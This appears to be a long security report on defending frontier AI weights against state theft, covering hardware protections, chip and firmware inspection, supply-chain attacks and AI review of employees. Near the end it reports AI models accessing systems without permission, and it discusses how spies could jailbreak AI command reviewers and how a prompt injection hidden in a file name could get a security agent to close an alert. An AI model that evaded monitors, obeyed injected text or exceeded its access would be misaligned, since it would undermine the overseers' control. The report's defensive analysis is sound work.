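Hardware and memory protections are meant to stop an intruder from getting a usable copy of the weights in the first place. The most mature is confidential computing, in which the processor keeps data in an isolated area that other software can't read. *AI Security Priorities* ranks it fourth in importance and ranks the secure weight module eighth. The module is a proposed device that would store the weights and run the model inside one sealed enclosure. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) proposes a software measure that scrambles how the weights are arranged in a chip's memory.

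| Protection | What it assumes | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | Dozens of hardware and software components all work as intended | Other software, or a cloud provider's staff, reading the weights during use | Probing the chip's memory directly |
| Secure weight module | The enclosure withstands a state's tampering, and the keys are safe | Any software copying the weights, even if an intruder controls the host computer | Distillation, and copies outside the module |
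| CloakLM | Nobody has compromised the host computer or its drivers | Making sense of raw data taken from memory or from the wires | An intruder on the host computer |

A secure weight module would have no operating system and would accept only a few commands, such as a request to run the model on a prompt. None of the commands would read out the weights, and the device could erase its keys if someone tried to open it. A device this simple may also be easier to prove correct than an ordinary AI chip. But *AI Security Priorities* estimates that a full module is several years from production, and companies working to prevent tampering by states estimate that tamper resistance alone will take 18 months to four years. The proposed design also wouldn't protect weights during training, because it only runs finished models.

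CloakLM works on existing chips. Serving software normally stores a model's weights in long, orderly stretches of memory, so a thief can easily piece the model together from a stolen memory dump. CloakLM loads the layers in random order, scatters the pieces and fills spare capacity on the wires between the processor and the AI chip with meaningless traffic. Jain and colleagues rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes of an unprotected model from a memory dump in about eight hours, but couldn't rebuild even 64 megabytes in that time when CloakLM was used. Loading a model took about 1.1 seconds longer per gigabyte, but running it was no slower.

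These results are weak evidence about how CloakLM would fare against a state, which could spend far more than eight hours on the puzzle. The researchers also simulated the wiretap instead of building one, and they aim only to make theft require more resources. CloakLM is still a useful complement to inference verification because it protects against someone who can tap the hardware but doesn't control the host computer. Inference verification is designed for an intruder who already controls the host.

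### Where AI labor helps

Agents can build and update the verifier, which has to reproduce every detail of how the serving software picks tokens. For example, some programs don't draw a random number when only one token is possible. A verifier that draws one anyway will use the wrong random numbers for the rest of the answer. Any change to the serving code could cause a similar mismatch, and agents can test each change against honest traffic before release. The agents need close supervision, since code for running and serving models was among the work OpenAI's agents did worst in October.

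Staff soon notice a verifier that is too strict because it raises false alarms, but they get no such sign when it is too lenient. The developer can test for leniency by attacking its own limits. Staff put a file of random data on an isolated test server, give agents full control of the server and measure how much of the file the agents can get past the cap and the verifier each day. Random data is a good stand-in for weights, and leaking it does no harm.

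Rinberg and colleagues do not determine how much a thief could gain from carefully chosen prompts, and agents could search for such prompts. If a prompt produced two acceptable choices at one token in 5 instead of one in 50, the thief could send data ten times faster. The developer could then tighten the threshold or block prompts of that type.

Agents can also investigate flagged traffic. They can rerun suspicious answers, check whether the flags began with a software update, and group the flags by customer, server or hour. No single grouping will catch every thief, because one might use a single account while another hides one bit of data in the first word of each of thousands of answers. Many flags will come from ordinary bugs, which the company wants to find anyway.

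Flagged answers can contain customers' private data or text written to mislead the agents that read them, so it is safer for agents to start with scores and counts under temporary pseudonyms and open the text only when those look suspicious. Staff should also decide in advance which patterns justify automatically slowing down an account or disconnecting a server, because a theft that takes two days leaves little time to deliberate.

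### Routes that bypass the limits

These checks on outgoing data don't stop someone from carrying out a drive or a whole server. A cap can make this route more attractive, since one drive can hold more than a tightly limited connection carries in a year. Forensic watermarks, hidden marks in the weights, can help the owner prove where a stolen copy came from. Brown and colleagues found them cheap and effective for that purpose, but watermarks don't prevent the theft.

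An intruder can also exploit the model without removing the weights, either by running it on the developer's own chips or by training another model on its answers (distillation). Verification does not detect distillation because the answers are genuine model outputs.

Copies of the weights stored elsewhere are probably the most common gap, because a cap on outbound data protects only the data centers that have one. An employee with valid credentials can upload a training snapshot to ordinary cloud storage. If an encrypted backup is stored on a poorly protected server, a thief can copy it from there and then needs only the decryption key from the secure site, which is small enough to fit under the cap.

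Agents can search the company's storage for forgotten copies of the weights, and staff can then delete them or move them to machines covered by the cap. The search has to be thorough, because a single copy on a machine with normal internet access can be stolen within hours, however tight the cap is elsewhere.

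## Checking chips, firmware and suppliers

Limits on outgoing data and proofs about software both assume that the hardware works as its makers describe. A state can make that assumption false by altering a chip or a device's firmware before delivery. AI agents can read chip designs and compiled programs in bulk, and in 2026 they found real flaws in both. They help less against a state that alters only a few machines, because the most revealing inspections destroy the chip and so can only be done on a sample.

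### From design file to rack

A server for AI work contains AI chips, an ordinary processor, memory and network cards. It usually also has a management controller, a small separate computer that lets staff restart or update the server remotely. Different companies design, manufacture and assemble these parts, so a state has many places to interfere.

| Stage | What a state could do | What someone can inspect | What AI adds |
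|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Plant a flaw through a designer, a design tool or a purchased block of circuitry | The design code, if the chip maker shares it | Reads all of the code, repeatedly |
| Fabrication | Add or swap circuits in the files that go to the factory | Microscope images of a few chips, which destroys them | Helps compare the images with the design |
| Firmware | Put a backdoor in an update, or steal the supplier's signing key | The compiled program, and sometimes its source code | Works out what the program does |
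| Shipping | Open the crate and add or exchange a part | Seals, weight, photographs and x-rays of every unit | Compares each image with one of a known good unit |
| Installation | Have a technician attach a device or load different firmware | Work records, camera footage and each machine's firmware version | Looks for records that contradict one another |
| Maintenance | Supply an altered spare part, or copy a discarded drive | Serial numbers, repair tickets and returned parts | Flags repairs that nobody requested |

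For shipping, installation and maintenance, the last column lists plausible uses of AI rather than measured results, but the threat at these stages is real. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked describe how the US National Security Agency intercepted network equipment on its way to customers, installed implants and sent it on.

The stages also differ in how many machines one act of tampering affects. A change to a chip's design affects every chip made from it, while someone who opens crates can alter only the units inside.

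### Comparing a finished chip with its design

A chip's logic consists mostly of standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each perform a simple operation. Someone at the factory, or someone who intercepts the design files, could add cells or replace one type with another. To look for such changes, an inspector grinds and etches away the back of the chip, photographs the lowest layer with an electron microscope and checks each cell against the design.

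Puschner, Moos and colleagues tried this on chips from four generations in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, first released in December 2022. Generations are named by feature size in nanometers, so newer chips have smaller numbers. The researchers couldn't alter finished chips, so Moos changed the design files after the chips were made, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. The rest of the team then searched 3.4 million cells for the 40 differences, without knowing what or where they were.

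The method detected 37 of the 40 changed cells, made up of all 16 added cells and 21 of the 24 replaced ones. All three misses were on the newest chip. The method also raised about 500 false alarms, some caused by dust.

Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same images in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*. They reduced each cell to the positions of its vias, the vertical connections that appear as bright dots, and averaged 50 examples of each cell type to remove noise. This method found all 24 replaced cells, but it raised thousands of false alarms on one chip where bright specks looked like vias.

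| Chip generation | Replaced cells found, 2022 | False alarms, 2022 | Replaced cells found, 2026 | False alarms, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | Over 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

Moos had chosen the replacements at random, and a knowledgeable attacker would choose ones that are harder to detect. Dorschel and colleagues found cells that do different things but look the same from the back. An inverter, which outputs the opposite of its input, can have the same via pattern as a buffer, which passes its input on unchanged. The 28-nanometer chip had five such pairs. The researchers designed a backdoor that swaps just two cells and makes a small processor treat every program as fully privileged. They didn't manufacture it, but they could tell from pictures of the cells that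 the swap would be invisible in images like these. A test that tried a forbidden operation would expose this backdoor. A backdoor that waits for a secret trigger could escape that test, but it would need more changed cells.

The defense adds little overhead if the chip's designers adopt it early enough. Banning the nine cell types in those five pairs from the 28-nanometer design increased the chip's size, delay and power use by less than 0.05% each. An AI developer that buys its chips can only ask the chip maker to adopt this defense.

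Applying the method to AI chips is much harder. Their features are far smaller than 28 nanometers, and Dorschel and colleagues expect cells to look even more alike as features shrink. The inspector also needs the design file, which chip makers guard closely. Imaging is also slow. Puschner and colleagues needed about 36 hours to image just under one square millimeter of the 28-nanometer chip. At that speed, a large AI chip of 800 square millimeters would occupy one microscope for more than three years. Faster microscopes, or imaging only the most sensitive parts, could shorten this. The detection software took only about four hours on the 28-nanometer chip, so even if AI made the analysis instant, the whole job would be only about a tenth shorter.

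### What a sample can miss

Because imaging destroys the chip, a developer can inspect only a sample. Suppose it inspects a fraction *f* of its chips, chosen at random, and an inspection recognizes an altered chip with probability *d*. If a state has altered *k* chips, the chance that the developer finds none of them is about

P = (1 − f × d)ᵏ.

For a developer with 100,000 chips:

| Share inspected | Chance of recognizing an altered chip | Ten altered chips all escape | 300 altered chips all escape |
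|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 90% | 5% |
| 1% | 50% | 95% | 22% |
| 26% | 100% | 5% | Almost never |
| 100% | 20% | 11% | Almost never |

Suppose a developer has about 100,000 chips and inspects a random 1,000 of them. Even if the inspection is perfect, it will miss every altered chip about 90% of the time if there are ten, and about 5% of the time if there are 300. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten, the developer would have to inspect about 26,000 chips, destroying them in the process. At $30,000 per chip, that would cost about $780 million.

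AI can raise *d* by reading the images better, but it doesn't raise *f*, because opening more chips still means buying and destroying them. Sampling therefore works well against tampering that affects every chip in a batch, since a single good inspection can reveal it, but badly against a state that knows which crates are going to a particular data center and alters only ten units.

Checks that leave the machine intact can be run on every machine. If cameras photograph every circuit board on arrival, AI can compare all the pictures with a reference, which would be too tedious for a human team. Even if this check catches only one altered board in five, it has an 89% chance of catching at least one of ten altered boards. That figure assumes that missing one altered board doesn't make the check more likely to miss the others. If someone adds the same well-hidden part to all ten, the check may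 miss them all. Photographs and x-rays of a board also won't reveal a changed cell inside a chip.

The developer can also reduce the risk from tampered hardware by assigning sensitive roles at random. Suppose it buys 1,000 identical servers and randomly picks 20 to hold decryption keys or approve access to the weights. If a state has altered ten of the 1,000, there is an 82% chance that none of those ten is picked. This works for small groups of critical machines, but not for the thousands of chips that run the model. The developer also has to pick the servers after delivery and apply the same precaution to spare parts.

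### AI review of chip designs and firmware

Engineers describe a chip in code, and software turns that code into a circuit layout. Agents can search this code for flaws much as they search a developer's own programs, but they have to find the flaws before fabrication, because nobody can patch the circuits afterward.

*MJOLNIR* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on real code. It studies roots of trust, the parts of a chip that check firmware before it runs and give other computers evidence that the machine can be trusted. The system gives agents a short description of what each project must protect and from whom. Some agents look for flaws file by file, a skeptical agent rejects weak findings, and another tries to demonstrate each remaining flaw with the project's own testing tools.

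AI agents scanned 72,000 lines of firmware and chip design code from three open-source projects, including Caliptra, a root of trust for data center chips. The maintainers confirmed 64 findings as previously unknown security bugs, though that total may count some bugs more than once. A scan of Caliptra's main firmware cost about $31 with Gemini 4 Argon, so a chip maker could afford to repeat it.

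A single scan misses many bugs. MacDonald and colleagues also tested the system on 34 known bugs that Caliptra's maintainers had fixed after the models' training data ended. Gemini 4 Argon found 17 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash found 10. The Flash agents initially spotted 18 but wrongly dismissed eight during their own review. When the researchers ran Flash five times on the same firmware, 16 of the 25 issues it reported appeared in only one run.

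All of these were ordinary bugs, whereas a saboteur would try to pick something that reviewers tend to dismiss. Seven of the 34 known bugs were missing precautions, such as code that should have erased a secret from memory after use, and neither model's final report included any of the seven. Even maintainers who judged the same finding agreed only about half the time on whether it was a security bug. MacDonald and colleagues also assume that the code contains nothing designed to manipulate the agents, which may not be true if a supplier's employee works for a foreign government.

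For *SecRTL-Bench*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026) planted 413 flaws in real open-source chip designs and tested nine models on them. The table shows how four of the models did with access to a reference database of hardware weaknesses. The location score, out of 100, compares the lines a model flagged with the faulty lines.

| Model | Detection rate | Location score | Flaws repaired | Repaired when told the location and type |
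|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91% | 5 | 26% | 73% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75% | 37 | 63% | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 74% | 51 | 71% | 98% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68% | 23 | 43% | 97% |

Of the four models, Claude Opus 5.5 was the best at judging whether a design had a flaw but the worst at locating it. The average design had nearly 3,800 lines in 17 files, so an engineer who is correctly told that a design has a flaw, but not where, still has most of the work to do. Once the models had the flaw's location and type, most could repair it.

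Even these scores may be too high. *AttackonCTF* (Rostami, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that models detected 83% of the flaws in a chip security contest largely by comparing the code with the version they expected, without reasoning about security. When the researchers rewrote the code without changing what it did, detection fell by up to 78.6%. Peng and colleagues also started from public designs, which the models may have seen in training. Comparison is still a good method for defenders, since a chip maker that trusts last year's design can have agents explain every difference in this year's.

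Attackers can also practice against detectors. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes an AI system that repeatedly restructures malicious circuits to hide them from neural-network detectors. It succeeded 83% of the time. The survey also notes that current AI tools don't account for which vendor to trust with what when one package combines chips from several companies, as many AI processors do.

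Firmware usually reaches the customer as a compiled program, without the names and structure that make source code readable. In *LLMs as Firmware Experts* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), agents delegated parts of a firmware image to other agents and produced about 5.6 times as many alerts per image as earlier agent systems, which is useful only if most of the alerts are real.

Vals AI's *ReverseEngBench* (2026) tests whether agents understand compiled programs, using software written from scratch so that models can't recognize it. By August, GPT-5.6 Sol had answered every question correctly for five of the six firmware programs, but for only 8% of the malware programs, many of which used techniques that make code hard to analyze. A developer can require suppliers to deliver firmware without these techniques and treat their presence as a warning sign.

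In a simpler check, the developer computes a digital fingerprint of the firmware installed on every machine and compares it with the approved version's fingerprint. This catches firmware that someone swapped during shipping, as long as a trustworthy chip takes the fingerprint, because altered firmware could report a false one. It doesn't catch a backdoor in the approved version.

### Software packages and the patient attacker

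A company's software also depends on thousands of packages that outsiders maintain. An attacker went to great lengths to compromise one such package, XZ Utils, a set of compression tools included in most Linux systems. For years, one volunteer maintained it.

In 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful improvements to the XZ Utils project. Other accounts, probably fake, complained about slow progress and urged the maintainer to share control. By 2023, Jia Tan was publishing new versions. Two of these, released in February and March 2024, contained a backdoor that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on many Linux servers through SSH.

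The attacker hid the malicious code in files that looked like damaged test data. The script that activated it was in the packaged release but not in the public source repository, where reviewers would normally look. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer than usual and traced the delay to XZ. He announced the discovery on March 29, 2024, before the bad versions reached most servers. Nobody has publicly identified the attacker, who used the name Jia Tan.

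Agents could check every package a developer uses for several of these signs. They can compare each release with its repository, ask what every unreadable file is for, and test whether an update slows anything down. These checks do not require exceptional skill, but people rarely do them for thousands of packages. The checks would not have revealed anything wrong with Jia Tan's first two years of contributions, which were mostly genuine improvements.

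Other attackers infect copies of a program without changing its source code. *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026) describes how hackers working for a state had recently replaced copies of the text editor Notepad++ with infected ones, which a review of its source code would not have detected.

To see whether AI can catch this kind of substitution, Grabowski and colleagues put backdoors into open-source network programs and gave agents only the compiled versions. The best model they tested, Claude Opus 4.6, found 49% of the backdoors, although a skilled human could have spotted them fairly easily. In one case, it found the instruction that let an outsider run commands, but decided it was probably a normal feature without checking where the commands came from.

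The models also reported problems in clean programs 28% of the time. At those rates, a developer screening 10,000 packages, one of them malicious, would get about 2,800 false alarms and have a roughly even chance of flagging the malicious package. Grabowski and colleagues think a practical tool needs a false-alarm rate below 0.001%, or fewer than one false alarm per ten such screenings.

Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, the leaderboard for the same test, lists a version of GPT-5.2 that found 46% of the backdoors with no false alarms. But the whole benchmark has only 33 tasks, so having no false alarms on its clean programs doesn't show that the model's false-alarm rate is anywhere near 0.001%. The listed models date from early 2026 or before, and current ones probably do better. Source code should also be easier to screen than compiled programs.

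A developer could wait a few weeks before installing new versions, to give others time to find a backdoor. But waiting also delays fixes for real flaws, and the first bad version of XZ had been public for nearly five weeks when Freund reported the backdoor. For programs that run near the weights, using fewer packages and building them from reviewed source code is safer.

### What inspection can't provide

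Only a handful of factories, most of them in Taiwan, can make the most advanced chips, and a developer can't watch what happens inside them. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers, Thiergart (2025) said there isn't time to move the supply chain to the United States, so developers need other controls to compensate. Thiergart and colleagues stress in their draft standard that hardware orders also take years of planning.

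A developer can compensate by making its security depend on fewer chips. A cap on outgoing data still works if some of the AI chips behind it have been tampered with, as long as the device that enforces the cap is sound. A data center needs few such devices, and they can be simple enough to use older chips with larger features, which are easier to image. The chips' designers can also avoid the cell types that look alike. A developer could then spend most of its inspection budget on these devices and on the machines that hold the keys.

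**Control over cloud partners.** A cloud provider is a supplier that keeps its access after delivery. It owns the servers, hires the technicians and chooses the spare parts, and its customers normally can't open the chips they rent. The October intruders at Fireworks AI regained access through a third-party cloud provider. AI agents can analyze a provider's maintenance logs and firmware records, but the provider supplies those records, so an intruder or a disloyal employee there may be able to change them.

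A developer with enough bargaining power can negotiate the right to remove randomly chosen servers for inspection, to have its own staff present during repairs and to destroy old drives itself. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked protocols for auditing AI companies and their systems seventh in importance. The paper discloses that Irregular, a company that employs several of its authors, sells such audits. Because a provider's technicians have access all year, even a good audit can miss what they do after the day of the visit.

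**Intelligence about suppliers.** AI agents can search company registers, customs records and job histories for thousands of suppliers and their subcontractors. This may uncover a hidden owner or a factory that doesn't exist. It probably wouldn't have exposed the intelligence agencies that secretly owned Crypto AG, because such information usually comes from another government's spies.

*AI Security Priorities* calls on governments to share classified threat intelligence with AI developers. Its experts ranked better sharing of threat information and incident reports second in importance. Governments may withhold intelligence to protect their sources, and someone at the company needs a security clearance to receive it. Thiergart considers the US clearance process too slow for the AI industry.

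A good tip can reduce the number of chips a developer has to open, which faster analysis can't do. If a government warns that ten altered chips are somewhere in a shipment of 500, the developer can open about 130 of them and have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. Without the tip, it would have to open 26,000 for the same chance.

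## Limiting what employees and AI agents can do

A government that can't tamper with a developer's hardware may find it easier to use someone who works there. Code review and proofs do little to stop someone the company has authorized to handle the weights. AI can review far more of what employees do than a human security team could, and it can take over tasks that would otherwise require giving people dangerous permissions. However, the agents that do this work also have insider access, and in 2026 models from OpenAI and Anthropic accessed computer systems without permission.

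### How a state gets an insider

A state can recruit an employee, threaten one, get its own candidate hired, or steal an employee's account. Citing the former FBI operative Eric O'Neill, Ma reports in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (2026) that recruitment may start at a conference, over drinks or on a dating app, and rarely starts with a request for secrets. The relationship moves unusually fast, and the new friend keeps asking about sensitive business. By the time security staff raise concerns, the target may be too attached to listen.

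Spies may target senior people as well as junior staff. Limits on access to model weights should therefore apply to executives as well as to other employees and AI agents.

*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned of planted hires in a filing before its stock market listing. The company said people using false identities had applied for jobs and that it expected more to apply. It also said state-backed groups could pressure staff after they join.

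A hacker can steal an employee's account without anyone's cooperation, and computers then treat the hacker as that employee. The intruders at Fireworks AI, for example, used the company's own credentials. Measures against disloyal staff therefore also work against many outside hackers.

In October, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder in a conference room. The complaint, described in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), alleges that the engineer repeatedly used a workplace software tool to look up meeting rooms, their capacities and their calendars, and that cameras showed the engineer near the room about six times without permission to use it. OpenAI said that its own models helped it analyze the device and work out who had planted it, and that it had no sign of the engineer taking weights. The lookups would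 have been hard to recognize as a warning, because employees look up meeting rooms all the time.

AI companies are hiring people who used to do counterintelligence for governments. Anthropic has hired 33 people for counterintelligence in 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024, according to Revelio Labs workforce data that Ma cites. OpenAI has hired 22, up from nine, and Nvidia has hired 16. Constantin reports that OpenAI recruited from the CIA, and that Anthropic hired from US intelligence for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff.

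Insider-threat investigators are hard to find. Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026) describes an OpenAI advertisement for a senior investigator with at least eight years' experience and a US security clearance. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent, says demand exceeds supply. AI labor is valuable here largely because it can save these investigators' time.

### Who counts as an insider

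Anthropic's current safeguards are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger safeguards for more capable models, defines these insiders as people who have lasting access to "systems that process model weights" or who can request temporary access. Taken literally, this definition could include many people at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose data centers run Anthropic's models.

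In a public exchange about the policy, a defender of Anthropic said "sophisticated insider" was meant for people with authorized access to the weights, but couldn't explain the wording. A critic replied that if this reading excludes executives and data center staff at the cloud companies, Anthropic has promised to stop them from stealing the weights. The critic doubted that it could, and guessed that tens to hundreds of people had both the opportunity and a motive. Some of them work for companies that compete with Anthropic.

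People disagree about what someone with physical access to a server can do. Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that no employee, however senior, can read customers' data, and the security firm NCC Group found no gaps in that design. This is good evidence that a data center manager couldn't simply log in and copy the weights. It is weaker evidence that the weights would be safe from a skilled team with unlimited time to take a server apart, because AI chip makers exclude physical attacks from the threats their memory protection covers.

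A developer can avoid much of the argument about definitions by listing people according to what they could do, whether or not they are authorized to do it, though the list will probably be longer than management expects. Agents can help by tracing which accounts, keys and maintenance roles give access to the weights, whether directly or indirectly, such as through the right to reset an administrator's password.

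### Four ways to use AI against insiders

In *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier* (Redwood Research, 2024), Buck Shlegeris proposed four ways to use AI against insiders. Each relies on AI labor being cheap and plentiful enough for a company to adopt rules that would be too tedious for people to carry out.

**Reviewing actions.** An AI reads every command an employee enters, along with its context, before the computer runs it. For example, if an engineer who is repairing a failed disk enters a command that copies a training snapshot to ordinary cloud storage, the AI reads the command and sees that the engineer is repairing a disk before any data is copied.

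1. The reviewing model receives the command, the repair ticket and the engineer's recent commands.
2. It judges how suspicious the command is. Repairing a disk doesn't require sending weights to outside storage.
3. If the command is very suspicious, the model blocks it and alerts someone else at the company.
4. If it is only somewhat suspicious, the command runs, and the model flags it for later review without telling the engineer.

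An AI can review every action. This resembles requiring two people to approve an action, but a company can only ask people to approve a few a day.

An engineer might write a command with a harmful side effect that the reviewer doesn't notice. The company can make this harder by no longer letting engineers enter commands and having an AI administrator do it instead. For example, an engineer asks the administrator, in plain English, to free up space on a certain machine. The administrator checks which files nobody needs, writes the command to delete them and reports what it deleted. The engineer no longer controls the exact wording of the command, where a harmful side effect could be hidden. But the administrator now holds permissions that used to belong to many people, so anyone who can mislead it gains a lot.

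**Writing fine-grained permissions.** Security engineers agree that each person and program should be able to do only what their job requires, but writing such narrow rules is slow. Shlegeris gives the example of SELinux, a tool for setting very detailed permissions on Linux, which few organizations outside the military use because it is annoying to configure.

To set permissions for a nightly backup program, for example, an agent runs it without any permissions on a test machine and notes which actions are blocked. It then checks the code to see whether the program needs each blocked action, allows the ones it does, and repeats this until the backup works. The final rules might let the program read two folders and write to one server. The agent has to check each action because, if someone has already tampered with the program, some of the blocked actions will be the attacker's. It also has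 to test rare events, such as restoring a backup after a crash, or the rules will block actions that staff need in an emergency.

AI agents can investigate the unusual events that existing security software flags, which people rarely have time to do. Suppose an account downloads 40 gigabytes from a research server at 3 a.m. An agent can check whether a scheduled job made the request, read the job's code, see who last changed it, and compare the time with building entry records. If it finds that a colleague's new program loads its data at night, it can close the alert. If nothing explains the download, it passes the evidence to a person.

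Shlegeris wrote that developers weren't planning measures like these but could adopt them quickly. By August 2026, Anthropic was using some of them on its own AI agents, with automatic filters on the most autonomous ones and automated review of changes to infrastructure code.

### Whether a spy can trick the reviewer

Shlegeris is very unsure whether these measures would greatly reduce overall security risk, but he thinks they could drastically reduce the risk of an insider taking large amounts of data if the AI understands the company's networks well. He sets aside the possibility that the reviewing model is working against the company, which would require further precautions.

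His main worry is jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to ignore its rules. A spy could put a comment in a script that persuades the reviewer that the script is harmless. Models have remained vulnerable to such tricks, but an employee has much less room to experiment than an anonymous outsider. Let *s* be the chance that an attempt succeeds unnoticed and *d* the chance that it gets the spy caught. If the spy keeps trying until one or the other happens, the chance of success is

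P = s / (s + d).

If *s* is 1% and *d* is 50%, the spy succeeds about 2% of the time. An outsider who can try 100 times without consequences, with the same 1% chance each time, succeeds 63% of the time.

However, Shlegeris notes that spies can practice by studying public models at home, or let their government do it. If practice raises *s* to 30%, the spy succeeds about 38% of the time. This practice is more useful when the reviewer is one of the developer's public models, so the developer has a reason to use a private version and change it often.

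The company can also keep text written by the spy away from the reviewer. An agent investigating unusual network traffic can often work from the times, sizes and destinations of transfers, without reading any text the suspicious program could have chosen. This works less well for reviewing commands, because the spy's text is what the reviewer has to assess.

### A million actions a day

Even a very accurate reviewer raises many false alarms if it reads everything. If employees and their programs take a million actions a day and the reviewer wrongly flags 0.1% of them, it raises 1,000 false alarms a day. At 15 minutes each, checking them would take 250 hours a day, or about 31 people working full time. That is nearly as many people as Anthropic hired for counterintelligence in the whole year.

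A second AI review can reduce this. If it looks into each alert more thoroughly and passes on only 1% of the false ones, people receive

1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 10

false alerts a day, which one person can check in a morning.

But every stage also misses some real cases. If the stages miss cases independently, the overall share caught is the product of the shares caught at each stage, as with finding and patching flaws.

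| First AI review catches | Second AI review catches | People catch | Real cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 73% |
| 90% | 50% | 90% | 41% |
| 99% | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 88% |
| 99% | 99% | 50% | 49% |

A second review strict enough to dismiss 99% of false alarms could easily dismiss half the real cases too, as in the second row. A more lenient review may be better. If it sent people 5% of false alarms instead of 1%, they would get 50 false alarms a day, which is still less than two people's work. This would be worthwhile if the second review then caught 90% of the real cases instead of 50%.

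The last row may be the most realistic. If a real case occurs once a year, the people at the end of the chain see more than 3,000 false alarms for each one, which makes it hard to stay alert. A developer can regularly plant fake cases to keep people attentive and to measure how many they miss.

A theft that takes many steps gives the company many chances to catch it. If the whole chain has only a 10% chance of catching each harmful action, a theft that requires 20 such actions has an 88% chance of being detected, again assuming independence. In practice, a trick that works once will probably work again, which would make detection less likely. Copying a decryption key may take only one action, so the company should block such actions until two people have approved them, however innocent they look.

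### How well detection works

Measuring how well AI catches disloyal employees is hard, because few companies have caught any and those that have don't publish their staff's records. Researchers mostly use artificial data. The best-known dataset comes from the CERT Division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which simulated the logins, emails, web visits and file copying of an imaginary company. CERT also wrote the malicious behavior, following a few fixed stories. A detector can score well by learning those stories, so a high score is weak evidence that it would catch a trained spy who is trying to look normal.

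The artificial data also tends to contain too many malicious insiders. One widely used version has 1,000 employees, 70 of them malicious. Suppose a detector catches 90% of malicious insiders and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. On this data it flags 63 malicious insiders and about nine innocent people, so 87% of its flags are correct. At a company with 5,000 employees and one spy, the same detector flags about 50 innocent people, and fewer than 2% of its flags are correct.

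Records of AI agents' activity are a partial substitute, because developers can store everything an agent does. After finding that its models had broken into outside systems during tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity for similar cases. A first stage flagged the 9.2 million records (1.9%) that showed simple signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed the flagged records, which would have taken people about 77 working years at a minute each.

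The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. This shows that a two-stage review is practical on a very large scale, but it is weak evidence about how much such a review misses. A review that caught only half of all cases would still have a 6% chance of finding all four, and Anthropic knew what the four looked like when it designed the search. A review can also miss incidents because the relevant records were never collected. An earlier, narrower search of about 141,000 records missed one incident because the agents that gathered the records overlooked some of the tests with internet access.

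Employees will probably be harder to catch than AI agents, because an agent's record often includes its reasoning and an agent can't meet an accomplice in person after work.

### Privacy, trust and who reviews the reviewers

A system that monitors every command employees enter can also monitor much else about them. OpenAI has reportedly built a version of ChatGPT that searches employees' messages for the source of leaks to the press. Huxiu describes security officers who recommend checking candidates' social lives and finances, and even using lie detectors. Some of these measures are legal in only some US states.

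The practical reasons for restraint in monitoring employees are at least as strong as the legal ones. If a foreign intelligence service threatens an engineer's parents, the company's best hope is that the engineer tells someone. Engineers are less likely to do that if they think the security team sees them as suspects. They may also move their conversations to personal phones, which the company can't monitor, or leave for a competitor. The employees most exposed to threats are often those with family abroad, and a poorly designed detector would flag the same people most often.

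A developer can reduce these drawbacks by limiting the review to systems that can reach weights or keys, and by telling staff what the review records and how long the developer keeps the records. It can also bar the security team from using the records for other purposes, such as finding out who complained to a journalist or a regulator. However, a narrower review can miss some threats. A review of commands, for example, would not have revealed a recorder behind a television.

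The people who run the review need oversight too. Whoever sets the reviewing model's instructions could tell it to ignore one account, so someone outside the security team should have to approve changes to those instructions. The model's decisions should go to a log that the security team can't edit. Executives are harder to oversee because, according to Huxiu, security teams usually can't overrule them. O'Neill recommends giving other people a way to step in when the boss won't listen. For example, a board member could receive certain alerts directly.

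Human reviewers also make honest mistakes. Anthropic uses automated monitors to find faulty training environments, the simulated tasks its models practice on. It found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of the monitors' warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in use for longer. It is now making warnings harder to dismiss.

### AI agents as insiders

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) argues that a misaligned model inside a government agency can pose the same risk as a human insider, and that existing insider programs have not adapted. It quotes the US government's definition of insider risk, which covers harm that someone with authorized access does "wittingly or unwittingly". An AI agent might do harm wittingly if it has goals of its own, or unwittingly if it follows instructions hidden in a file.

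*I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) draws ideas from personnel security, the practice of vetting and supervising trusted staff. A company can put a model through thousands of staged temptations before giving it access, which it can't do with a job candidate. But it might run 10,000 copies of the same model, and they would all share any weakness.

Security agents are especially attractive targets because they hold credentials for sensitive machines. The agents that search for flaws also produce a list of unfixed flaws, which a foreign intelligence service would otherwise have to spend years compiling. Outsiders can try to misdirect an agent by placing instructions in text it will read, a technique called prompt injection. For example, an intruder could give a file a name that reads like a note from the security team asking the agent to close the alert.

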